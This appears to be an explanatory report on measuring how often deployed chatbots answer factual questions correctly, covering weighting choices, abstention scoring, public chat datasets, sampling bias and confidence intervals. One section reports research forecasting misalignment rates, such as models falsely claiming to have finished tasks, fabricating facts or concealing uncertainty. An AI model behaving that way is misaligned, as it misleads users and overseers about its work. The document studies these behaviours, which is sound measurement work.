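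The success rate is 93.1% averaged over queries and 85.6% averaged over users. Heavy users make up 5% of users but send two thirds of the queries. If an update lowered their success rate to 87% and raised the light users' rate to 88%, the query-weighted rate would fall to 87.3% and the user-weighted rate would rise to 88.0%. The developer could then truthfully report either a decline or an improvement.

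Weighting by query suits someone who wants to know how many wrong answers a product gives. Weighting by user better reflects a typical customer's experience, though it gives equal weight to a person who tried the product once and a person who relies on it daily.

Chatterji and colleagues drew two kinds of sample from about 130,000 users. One represents users in proportion to how many messages they sent, and the other takes up to six messages from each user. Pooling the messages in the second sample still gives less weight to users who sent fewer than six. An evaluator who wants to weight users equally should average each user's results first.

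Long conversations raise a similar problem. For their main sample, the researchers picked conversations at random and then one message from each. A message in a forty-message conversation was therefore one-fortieth as likely to be picked as a message sent on its own. The researchers describe reweighting the sample to match the total number of messages sent each day, but this doesn't correct for conversation length. If people settle factual questions in a message or two but send twenty when working on a draft, information seeking makes up less than 24% of all messages.

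Weighting by expected harm means counting some errors more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of queries are dangerous to get wrong, such as those about drug doses or legal deadlines, and that the model gets 10% of these wrong and 4% of the rest. The ordinary error rate is 4.1%. If each dangerous query counts ten times as much as any other, the weighted rate is 5.0%, and if it counts fifty times as much, 7.0%. No amount of data can determine whether ten or fifty is right, and the weighted rate is no longer a share of anything a reader could picture.

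Publishing a separate rate for the dangerous queries is usually clearer. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.2, using a classifier to pick out five subject areas, including law and finance, and reporting hallucination rates below 1% in each with browsing on. It later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). But a relative reduction doesn't give the level, since a fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%.

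### Wrong claims and wrong responses

An answer to one query may contain dozens of *claims*, statements that someone could check one at a time. An evaluator can report the share of claims that are wrong, the share of answers with any error, or the share of answers with a major error.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major factual error. Like the earlier GPT-5 figures, both come from prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI shows the results in charts, and Marina Lyubimova, writing for the site AIgazine, gives these values:

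| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The response figures are close to those in OpenAI's launch post, which lists "ChatGPT answers without errors" as 91.2% for GPT-5.1 and 93.9% for GPT-5.2 with search on, leaving 8.8% and 6.1% with errors. The GPT-5.1 figures are identical, so OpenAI probably also counted only major errors in the post, in which case some of the answers "without errors" contain minor ones. The GPT-5.2 figures, 5.8% and 6.1%, may differ because of a different run or setting.

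A reader who saw only "0.8%" would think GPT-5.2 far more reliable than one who saw only "5.8%". To see how the two are related, suppose that each claim has the same chance $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with $n$ claims then contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.8%, this is 5.5% for 7 claims, 14.8% for 20 and 33.1% for 50. A rate of 5.8% is therefore about what we would expect if each response had seven claims and all errors were major. We would also expect it if each response had 20 claims and three in eight errors were major, because the chance of a major error would then be 0.3% per claim. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which is the case. The card's section on hallucinations also doesn't explain what makes an error major, so readers can't judge how much harm the remaining errors might do.

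Errors in the same response are rarely independent. If a model confuses two politicians with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the party and the dates of office wrong together. Take 1,000 invented responses of 20 claims each, with 160 of the 20,000 claims wrong, which is 0.8%:

| How the 160 wrong claims fall | Responses with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same response | 16.0% |
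| Independently | 14.8% on average |
| Five in each affected response | 3.2% |
| Twenty in each affected response | 0.8% |

More generally, if the error rate $\pi$ varies across responses, with average $p$, the share of responses with at least one error is $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-\pi)^n]$. This is at most the simple formula's $1-(1-p)^n$, and it falls as the error rates vary more.

Even if errors aren't independent, GPT-5.2's responses must average at least 0.058 wrong claims each, because every response with a major error contains at least one wrong claim. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, the responses must average at least seven claims each.

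The claim error rate also depends on how finely the grader divides an answer. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" could count as one claim or three. GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell from 4.5% in OpenAI's August 2025 test to 1.1% in the December figures, while its response error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models in such comparisons, but a model update seems unlikely to explain both changes. A different set of prompts, or a grader that splits answers into more claims, is a more plausible explanation. Either way, the August and December figures shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

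Longer answers can hide an improvement or create one. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims in each. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer wrong claims, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 makes about a quarter more claims per response. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether users wanted the extra claims. (Like the GPT-6 Astra test, this one used conversations in which users had flagged an error.)

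The response is the natural unit for a success rate, because a user sends a query and gets back a whole response. An error rate per claim gives a forty-claim essay as much weight as forty one-line answers, and a model can lower it by padding its answers with easy facts. But counting every response with any error as a failure treats a misspelt middle name like a wrong drug dose, so the success rate needs a severity threshold, with a written definition and examples.

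OpenAI measured errors in GPT-6 Astra's responses in two ways. One measure counts responses that contain any error, and the other counts only those that repeat the specific error a user had flagged. The second measure lets users decide which errors count, and they flag mistakes that they notice and care about. It will therefore miss errors that no user can notice, which may do the most damage.

### Scoring a model that declines to answer

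Several common scoring rules, applied to the SimpleQA results of gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong, 52% abstentions) and o4-mini (24%, 75% and 1%), give these scores:

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Right answers, out of questions attempted | 46% | 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
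| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Right minus one fiftieth of wrong | 21.5 | 22.5 | o4-mini |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, o4-mini scores $24-75\lambda$ and the other model scores $22-26\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda=2/49$, or about 0.04, so o4-mini comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true in a pub quiz, but probably in few other uses.

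The penalty also determines when a model should answer. An answer with probability $c$ of being right scores $c-\lambda(1-c)$ on average, which is positive when $c>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is 1, and more than 75% confident if the penalty is 3. With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and the chance of being right is 1 in 365. OpenAI argues that most leaderboards reward guessing in this way, and that they should penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

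But a model that refused every question would score 0 on "right minus wrong" and beat both of these models. Abstaining can also be a serious failure on users' questions, many of which are much easier than SimpleQA's. Someone who asks when the clocks go back and gets "I'm not sure" has not been helped. Sometimes, though, abstaining is the best response, because the information isn't public or the question is too ambiguous to answer without clarification. An evaluator should therefore count an abstention as a failure if the answer was available and as a success if it wasn't. The evaluator should also publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that readers can apply their own penalty.

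The last rule in the table is what Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls the "hallucination rate". It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the firm's test of factual recall, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% of the questions right and had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%), not 81%, and Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 39%.

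This rate can get worse when a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 40%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 25 of the questions it abstained on. The model now gets 75 right, still gets 20 wrong and abstains on 5, so its hallucination rate doubles to 80%.

The firm's results from autumn 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters among current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (right minus wrong), with 54 against Fable's 46, and its hallucination rate was 11%. From these figures one can work out the rest:

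| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it more often gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each wrong answer, Fable scores higher when $\lambda$ is below about 0.54, and Carbon scores higher above that. The choice between them is much closer than the one between OpenAI's two small models. Someone who checks every answer before using it might reasonably prefer Fable, and someone who doesn't should prefer Carbon, at least for questions like these.

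For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, and most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Argon's 4% therefore measures how it behaves when it fails on a hard set of questions, and it can't be compared with the 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to ChatGPT-like prompts that had a major error.

### A written specification

A specification that settles all these choices can fit into one paragraph. This one is for an invented product:

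The success rate of Assistant 3 is the share of factual queries that it answers acceptably. It covers queries from logged-in adults in the United Kingdom on the free and paid consumer plans from 1 to 30 September 2026, with web search and all other settings as those users had them. A query is one user message plus the earlier turns that the model saw. It is factual if an adequate answer must state at least one fact that a stranger could check, and the evaluator decides this before seeing any answer. Every factual query has equal weight. An answer is acceptable if it gives the facts that the user asked for and contains no major error, meaning a false claim that could change what a reasonable person does or concludes about the matter. An abstention is a success if the query was too ambiguous to answer or if no public source contained the answer on the day of the query. Any other abstention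 is a failure. The evaluator also publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the share of claims that are wrong, the success rate with equal weight for each user, and separate rates for medical, legal and financial queries.

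## Obtaining real queries and checking whom they represent

Assistant 3 is an invented product, so we can suppose its developer has complete logs of what people asked. Real evaluators have to work with the queries they can get, and every source leaves out some users and some kinds of question.

A little algebra shows when that matters. Let $\pi(x)$ be the chance that query $x$ gets into the collection, $\bar\pi$ the average of that chance over all queries, and $r(x)$ the chance that the model answers $x$ acceptably. On average, the success rate on the collected queries differs from the true rate by

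$$R_{\text{collected}}-R_P=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,r)}{\bar\pi}.$$

If a query's chance of being included is unrelated to whether the model answers it correctly, the collection gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, however unusual the users are. If the two are related, the estimate is biased, and collecting more queries from the same source doesn't fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of queries are medical, that the model gets 85% of these and 95% of the rest right, and that people are half as likely to share a medical conversation as any other. The true rate is 94.0% and the rate in the collection is 94.5%, a difference most evaluators could accept. Choosing queries because a model got them wrong biases the estimate far more.

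### Developers' logs

A developer's own logs are the closest thing to production traffic, but the developer rarely uses all of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers worked from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI's employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them. According to the paper, its estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

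Some of these gaps exclude factual questions, such as when the notice period ends in a lease the user has uploaded. People may also prefer to ask about a symptom or a debt in a temporary chat, which the sample excludes too.

The paper doesn't give the share of traffic that remained after these exclusions, so a reader can't put bounds on the possible error. Suppose a log covers 70% of a product's factual queries and the success rate on those is 95%. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. If the evaluator has reason to think the model gets at least 85% of the missing queries right, the range narrows to 92.0% to 96.5%.

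### Public chat collections

Outsiders mostly rely on two public collections of about a million conversations each. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of them, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In exchange, users let the researchers publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm it before they could type anything. The published conversations run from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

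People who take up such an offer are not representative of ChatGPT's users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they may have lower incomes, live in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or want to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also suggests that the free service may have attracted sensitive or disallowed uses. About 22% of WildChat's users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. When Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of opening prompts in English, 61.9% were requests for help with writing and only 6.3% were requests for factual information.

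Even at 6.3%, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 6,300 factual queries, which an evaluator can pick out. The evaluator still has to check whether those queries resemble the factual questions that ordinary users ask.

There is some evidence that they don't. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations over six months. In WildChat they fell from 32.2% to 16.6% over about a year and a half. WildChat's users also resembled Copilot's most frequent users more than its occasional ones. (Copilot isn't a neutral yardstick either, since people who open a search engine's chatbot have probably come to look something up.)

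Frequent Copilot users completed their tasks more often than occasional users, which is weak evidence that WildChat's queries are easier for a model to answer well. It is weak because a model decided which tasks were complete, and when Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge a sample, the two agreed on only 62% of it.

The newest WildChat data may not be the best to use. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later months from people sending many prompts with identical wording for jobs such as translation, as if the service were a free API. They excluded all data from September 2024 onwards.

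The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains conversations from April to August 2023 on two websites where people try out models, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. The collection's creators deliberately left duplicates in. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. People testing a chatbot may ask questions they already know the answer to or expect it to get wrong, which isn't typical of someone who needs the answer.

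A third kind of collection gathers conversations that people chose to publish through a link. *ShareChat* (2025) points out that these users didn't know that researchers would collect their conversations, so they had no reason to behave differently while chatting. But they probably shared only conversations they considered appropriate or valuable. They might not share a chat in which the model got a date wrong, or they might share it because the mistake was funny.

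### Search queries, panels and model-written queries

Before chatbots, the best-known source of real questions was Google's search engine. Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, contains queries of at least eight words that several users entered within a short time and for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top search results. It therefore lacks short questions, questions that only one person asks, and questions about things Wikipedia doesn't cover. The Warsaw students' questions averaged 6.8 words, which is below the eight-word minimum. Search queries also lack the earlier turns of a conversation.

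A researcher can instead recruit a panel, a group of people who agree to hand over their chat histories or write down questions they would ask. The researcher then knows who the members are and can match them to the users in the specification by age, country or occupation. But panel members know that someone will read what they write, and they can leave out anything embarrassing. Questions written on request may also be more carefully worded than questions people ask when they need an answer.

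Queries written by a model raise no privacy problem, and a developer can produce as many as it likes. Their weakness is that whoever writes the instructions decides how common each kind of query is, so they cannot reveal the input distribution. They also vary too little. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other sets:

| Set | Who wrote the prompts | Average length in tokens (standard deviation) | Turns in English | User turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool |
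|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 (15) | 100% | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 (261) | 100% | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers online | 33 (70) | 56% | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their chats | 94 (626) | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | 70 (143) | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of the free service | 296 (1,609) | 53% | 6.05% |

Prompt length in tokens (words or parts of words) has a very large standard deviation in WildChat because some people paste whole documents into the chat. Alpaca's model-written prompts contain almost no such documents. ShareGPT and WildChat both consist of conversations with OpenAI's models, yet the moderation tool flagged WildChat's users 38 times as often. Some of that gap must come from ShareGPT users not publishing certain conversations, and some from the kinds of use that WildChat's free service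 attracted. The rate for ordinary ChatGPT users could lie anywhere between the two.

### What removing identifying details takes out

Before publishing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten languages. They also replaced each user's IP address with a code. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, other researchers later told Zhao's team about identifying details that remained, and the team took steps to remove those too.

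Filters can also make a question unanswerable, for example by deleting the name from a question about when somebody became prime minister. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started with 516,771 distinct English opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and discarded the 30.9% that contained redactions. Many of the discarded prompts were presumably about people.

Models tend to do worse on people than on most other subjects. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, had 15 models describe people, places and other named things that WildChat's users had mentioned. For 14 of the 15, the share of claims that were unsupported was higher for people than for places. Web pages supported 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about people and 92% of its claims about places. So a filter that removes questions about people will probably make a model's success rate look too high. A developer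 could avoid this by replacing the names of private individuals but keeping those of public figures, or by grading the original queries in-house and publishing only the totals.

### Measuring how close two sets of queries are

An evaluator who has a public collection and some information about the real users can compare the two. Length and language are easy to check. To compare topics or tasks, the evaluator first sorts the queries into categories. Hicke and Tomlinson then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of category shares, $p_k$ and $q_k$, with their midpoint $m_k=(p_k+q_k)/2$:

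$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. If queries are divided only into factual lookups and everything else, the final lookup shares of 49.2% in Copilot and 16.6% in WildChat give a divergence of 0.09. That seems small for a threefold difference, so a divergence is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the divergence between two months of the same log.

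Broad categories can also hide large differences. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of WildChat requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. An evaluator who used only categories such as "creative writing" and "science" would have missed both.

Embeddings make it possible to compare sets of prompts without sorting them into categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhao, Ren and colleagues computed embeddings for 10,000 opening prompts from each set and plotted them in two dimensions. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with those of the other sets and covered additional areas. This suggests that WildChat contains most kinds of prompt found elsewhere, which is what reweighting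 requires. The overlap is little evidence of how common each kind is, because a set with 1% medical questions and a set with 30% could overlap just as well.

Kaur used several of these measures in July 2026 to compare two sets of red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The red-team prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when she compared words and 0.19 when she compared embeddings. Their similarity to the LMSYS queries was 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. Two other distance measures also separated the red-team sets from the LMSYS queries, but they showed the two red-team sets to be about as far from each other.

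The threefold gap in similarity is partly due to the narrowness of the red-team sets. Prompts in any narrow set will look more similar to one another than to those in a varied set, and Kaur doesn't report how similar the LMSYS queries are to one another. She also warns that the LMSYS queries represent only ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the red-team prompts are from real attacks. The queries don't fully represent ordinary use either, because the website's visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers.

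Two sets can match on all of these measures and still differ in difficulty. For example, "Who won the 2022 World Cup?" and "Who won the 1954 Swiss Cup?" have the same length, language and topic, but the second is harder. An evaluator with even a few hundred real queries can make a better check by running one model on the real and public queries and comparing its success rates within each category. The public queries are a poor substitute in categories where the rates differ.

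### Does WildChat predict production rates?

OpenAI has both kinds of data and has compared them on a large scale, though for misbehaviour rather than factual errors. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final response. GPT-5 Thinking then checked every response for 11 kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment, and eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For each model, Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 production conversations.

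The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and the predictions from WildChat were mostly of the right order of magnitude. The best-fit line had a slope of 1.2, where 1 would mean that predicted and actual rates rise in proportion, and the correlation was 0.65. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. This is better than one might have expected, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

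For the misalignment categories, the average error was a factor of 3.6. It rose to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. The error grew most, roughly threefold, for "concealed uncertainty", in which a model presents uncertain information as certain.

Predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most relevant to agentic use, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. The six include "fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty", the two categories closest to factual accuracy.

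But the 37 can't be a typical error for the agentic group. That group contains six of the eight misalignment categories, so if its errors were usually that large, the average for all eight couldn't be 3.6, and 95% of all predictions couldn't be within a factor of 11. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain how they averaged, but a few very large errors on rare behaviours could produce the 37. They also don't report a separate error for fabricated facts.

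"Fabricated facts" covers only a small part of what users would call a wrong answer. The companion paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, defines the category as presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't, so a wrong date that the reasoning treats as correct doesn't count. In production, the grader found this behaviour in 0.27% of GPT-5.2's responses, whereas 5.8% of the same model's responses to ChatGPT-like prompts had a major factual error. Even a forecast based on OpenAI's recent logs was too low for GPT-5.4, predicting 127 cases per 100,000 responses when the production rate was 322.

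The companion paper also reports smaller errors for WildChat than the blog post does:

| | Blog post | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 5 | 3 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) |
| Average error for misalignment categories, grader sees the reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| The same, grader doesn't see the reasoning | 4.0× | 3.1× |
| WildChat's errors compared with those of OpenAI's own logs | 1.86 times as large | 1.39 times as large (2.44× against 1.75×) |
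| Telling models apart | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within categories | Right about which of two models did better in 63.9% of cases |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models, o3 and GPT-5. The figures in the fourth row also aren't directly comparable, because the blog's figure accompanies its 95% range and the paper's figures are averages.

An error of this size matters more for factual accuracy than for rare misbehaviour. If a problem occurs in one response in 10,000, knowing the rate to within a factor of 2.44 is useful. But if a model answers 5% of factual queries wrongly, a forecast off by the same factor could put its success rate at 88% or 98%. Nobody has published an equivalent test for ordinary factual errors, though OpenAI could run one with the same two sets of conversations.

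### How selection after collection spoils a sample

FactBench and WildHallucinations both start with real conversations, but neither ends up with a representative sample of queries. FactBench's makers reduced LMSYS-Chat-1M in stages:

| Prompts kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| Distinct English opening prompts of at least 32 characters | 516,771 |
| Those without redactions, duplicates or near-duplicates | 294,333 |
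| Those that fitted into a cluster of similar prompts | 151,631 |
| Those whose answers a web search could check | about 70,000 |
| Those that two models rated highly for clarity, breadth of interest and feasibility | about 4,200 |
| Those whose recorded answers had the most false or unverifiable content | 1,000 |

Some of these steps probably made the set easier. The clustering step removed nearly half of the remaining prompts as too specific, and the feasibility rating counted against questions about current events. The last step made the set much harder. Fewer than one prompt in 500 remained, and a success rate on those prompts can't be converted into a rate for the original half million.

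Fatahi Bayat and colleagues designed FactBench to collect prompts that expose models' errors, not to represent users' queries in general. Scores on it depend heavily on which models' errors were used to select the prompts. One part consists of prompts on which strong models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, had done badly, and another consists of prompts on which weaker models had done badly. When GPT-4o was later tested, 75.7% of its claims were supported on the first part and 91.6% on the second.

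WildHallucinations keeps the subjects that users mentioned but discards their questions. It extracted names from English, non-toxic messages in WildChat, then removed names with several meanings and names for which it found no usable web page. About 7,900 names remained, 52% of them without a Wikipedia page. It then asked every model, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]?" A user who mentioned the Peugeot 508 might have wanted to know its towing capacity, but a model can score well by saying that it is a French car. Each name also counts once, regardless of how many users mentioned it. Because ambiguous names were removed, the test can't detect when a model confuses two people who share a name.

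The user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's recent system cards are not a random sample. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls them "not a representative slice of all production traffic", and OpenAI gives a similar warning in the GPT-6 Astra card.

Such a set can also favour a new model over the old one whose errors selected it. Take two invented models that are equally good. Each has its own weak spots, covering 10% of queries, where it errs half the time, and it never errs elsewhere. Half of the old model's weak spots are also weak spots for the new one. Now collect the queries that the old model got wrong and give them to both models:

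| Invented error rates | All queries | Queries the old model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original answers | 5% | 100% |
| Old model, asked again | 5% | 50% |
| New model | 5% | 25% |

The old model improves from 100% errors to 50% without changing at all, because some of its mistakes were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The new model does better still, because the selection targeted the old model's weak spots and only half of them are its own. If $e_o(x)$ and $e_n(x)$ are the two models' chances of getting query $x$ wrong, their expected error rates on the selected queries are

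$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_o^2]}{\mathbb{E}[e_o]}\quad\text{for the old model and}\quad\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_o e_n]}{\mathbb{E}[e_o]}\quad\text{for the new one.}$$

If the two models' error chances have the same mean and spread across queries, the second rate can't be higher than the first, and it is lower unless the two models' error chances match on every query.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. It also reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. In the models' cards, OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior models". If many of the flags in the first comparison came from GPT-5.5's users, some or all of the slight improvement could be an artefact of choosing conversations in which GPT-5.5 had made errors. Elsewhere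 in the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges this effect when it attributes older models' poor results on a set of adversarial prompts to the prompts having been designed to defeat earlier models. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't include a similar caution. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of conversations, or equal numbers of flagged conversations from users of both models, which OpenAI could collect only after release.

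*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows that selecting prompts can make forecasts less accurate even when every prompt comes from production. It compares two ways of predicting whether a type of prohibited content will become more or less common with a new model. One uses production prompts chosen because earlier models responded badly to them, and the other uses ordinary production conversations. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the selected prompts gave the right direction seven times and the ordinary conversations 12 times. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, assistance with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts but fell from 35 to 20 cases per 100,000 responses in production.

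### What outsiders can check

Because users' conversations are private, only a model's developer can draw a random sample of its traffic. Sheahan and Carroll could test predictions based on WildChat only because they work at OpenAI, and anyone else who uses WildChat has to trust their results. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether it would work as well for other companies' models. The companion paper raises this doubt and encourages other developers to run the same test.

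Public queries still allow some comparisons that private logs don't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each response was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, but anyone can repeat the test with a different judge.

Developers could help outsiders without releasing any conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson couldn't publish the Copilot data, but they reported how often people used Copilot for each kind of task, and they released their code and their labels for WildChat. An outsider could use these to weight WildChat's queries to match Copilot's mix of tasks in 2024, though the weighted queries could still differ from Copilot's in other ways.

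## Drawing the sample and stating the uncertainty

A million answers are too many for either a developer with complete logs or an outsider with a public collection to grade, so both grade a sample. The way they draw it determines how to calculate the rate and how large its margin of error should be. The rates below are failure rates because failures are rarer than successes and easier to count.

### A simple random sample

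The simplest method is to number every query in the log and have a computer pick, say, 1,000 of them at random. (The first 1,000 queries after midnight won't do, because people ask different things at night.) Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers fail. The estimated failure rate $\hat r$ is 5%, and its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{1000}}\approx 0.0069.$$

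The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 5% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points. If the evaluator drew many such samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the log's true rate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the grader's mistakes or queries missing from the log.

To estimate a failure rate $r$ within a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about $1.96^2\,r(1-r)/m^2$ queries. At a failure rate of 5%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,825 queries, and a margin of half a point takes about 7,300. The size of the log hardly matters, because a random sample of 1,000 queries gives about as precise an estimate for a log of a billion queries as for a log of 100,000.

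This interval relies on the estimate following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are few. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. With $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat r+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat r(1-\hat r)+z^2}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

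| Result | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failures in 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 2 failures in 200 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates in the second row and has zero width in the third, which implies certainty. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 13% of random samples of 200 contain no failures, as in the third row. The intervals from those samples exclude the true rate, so fewer than 87% of nominal 95% intervals contain it.

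Miller recommended the normal interval for language-model tests in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, where they simulated tests with true rates anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They agree that the normal interval works with thousands of questions. But if an evaluator grades 2,000 queries and reports a separate rate for the 40 legal ones, the normal interval for that rate is unreliable because it is based on only 40 questions.

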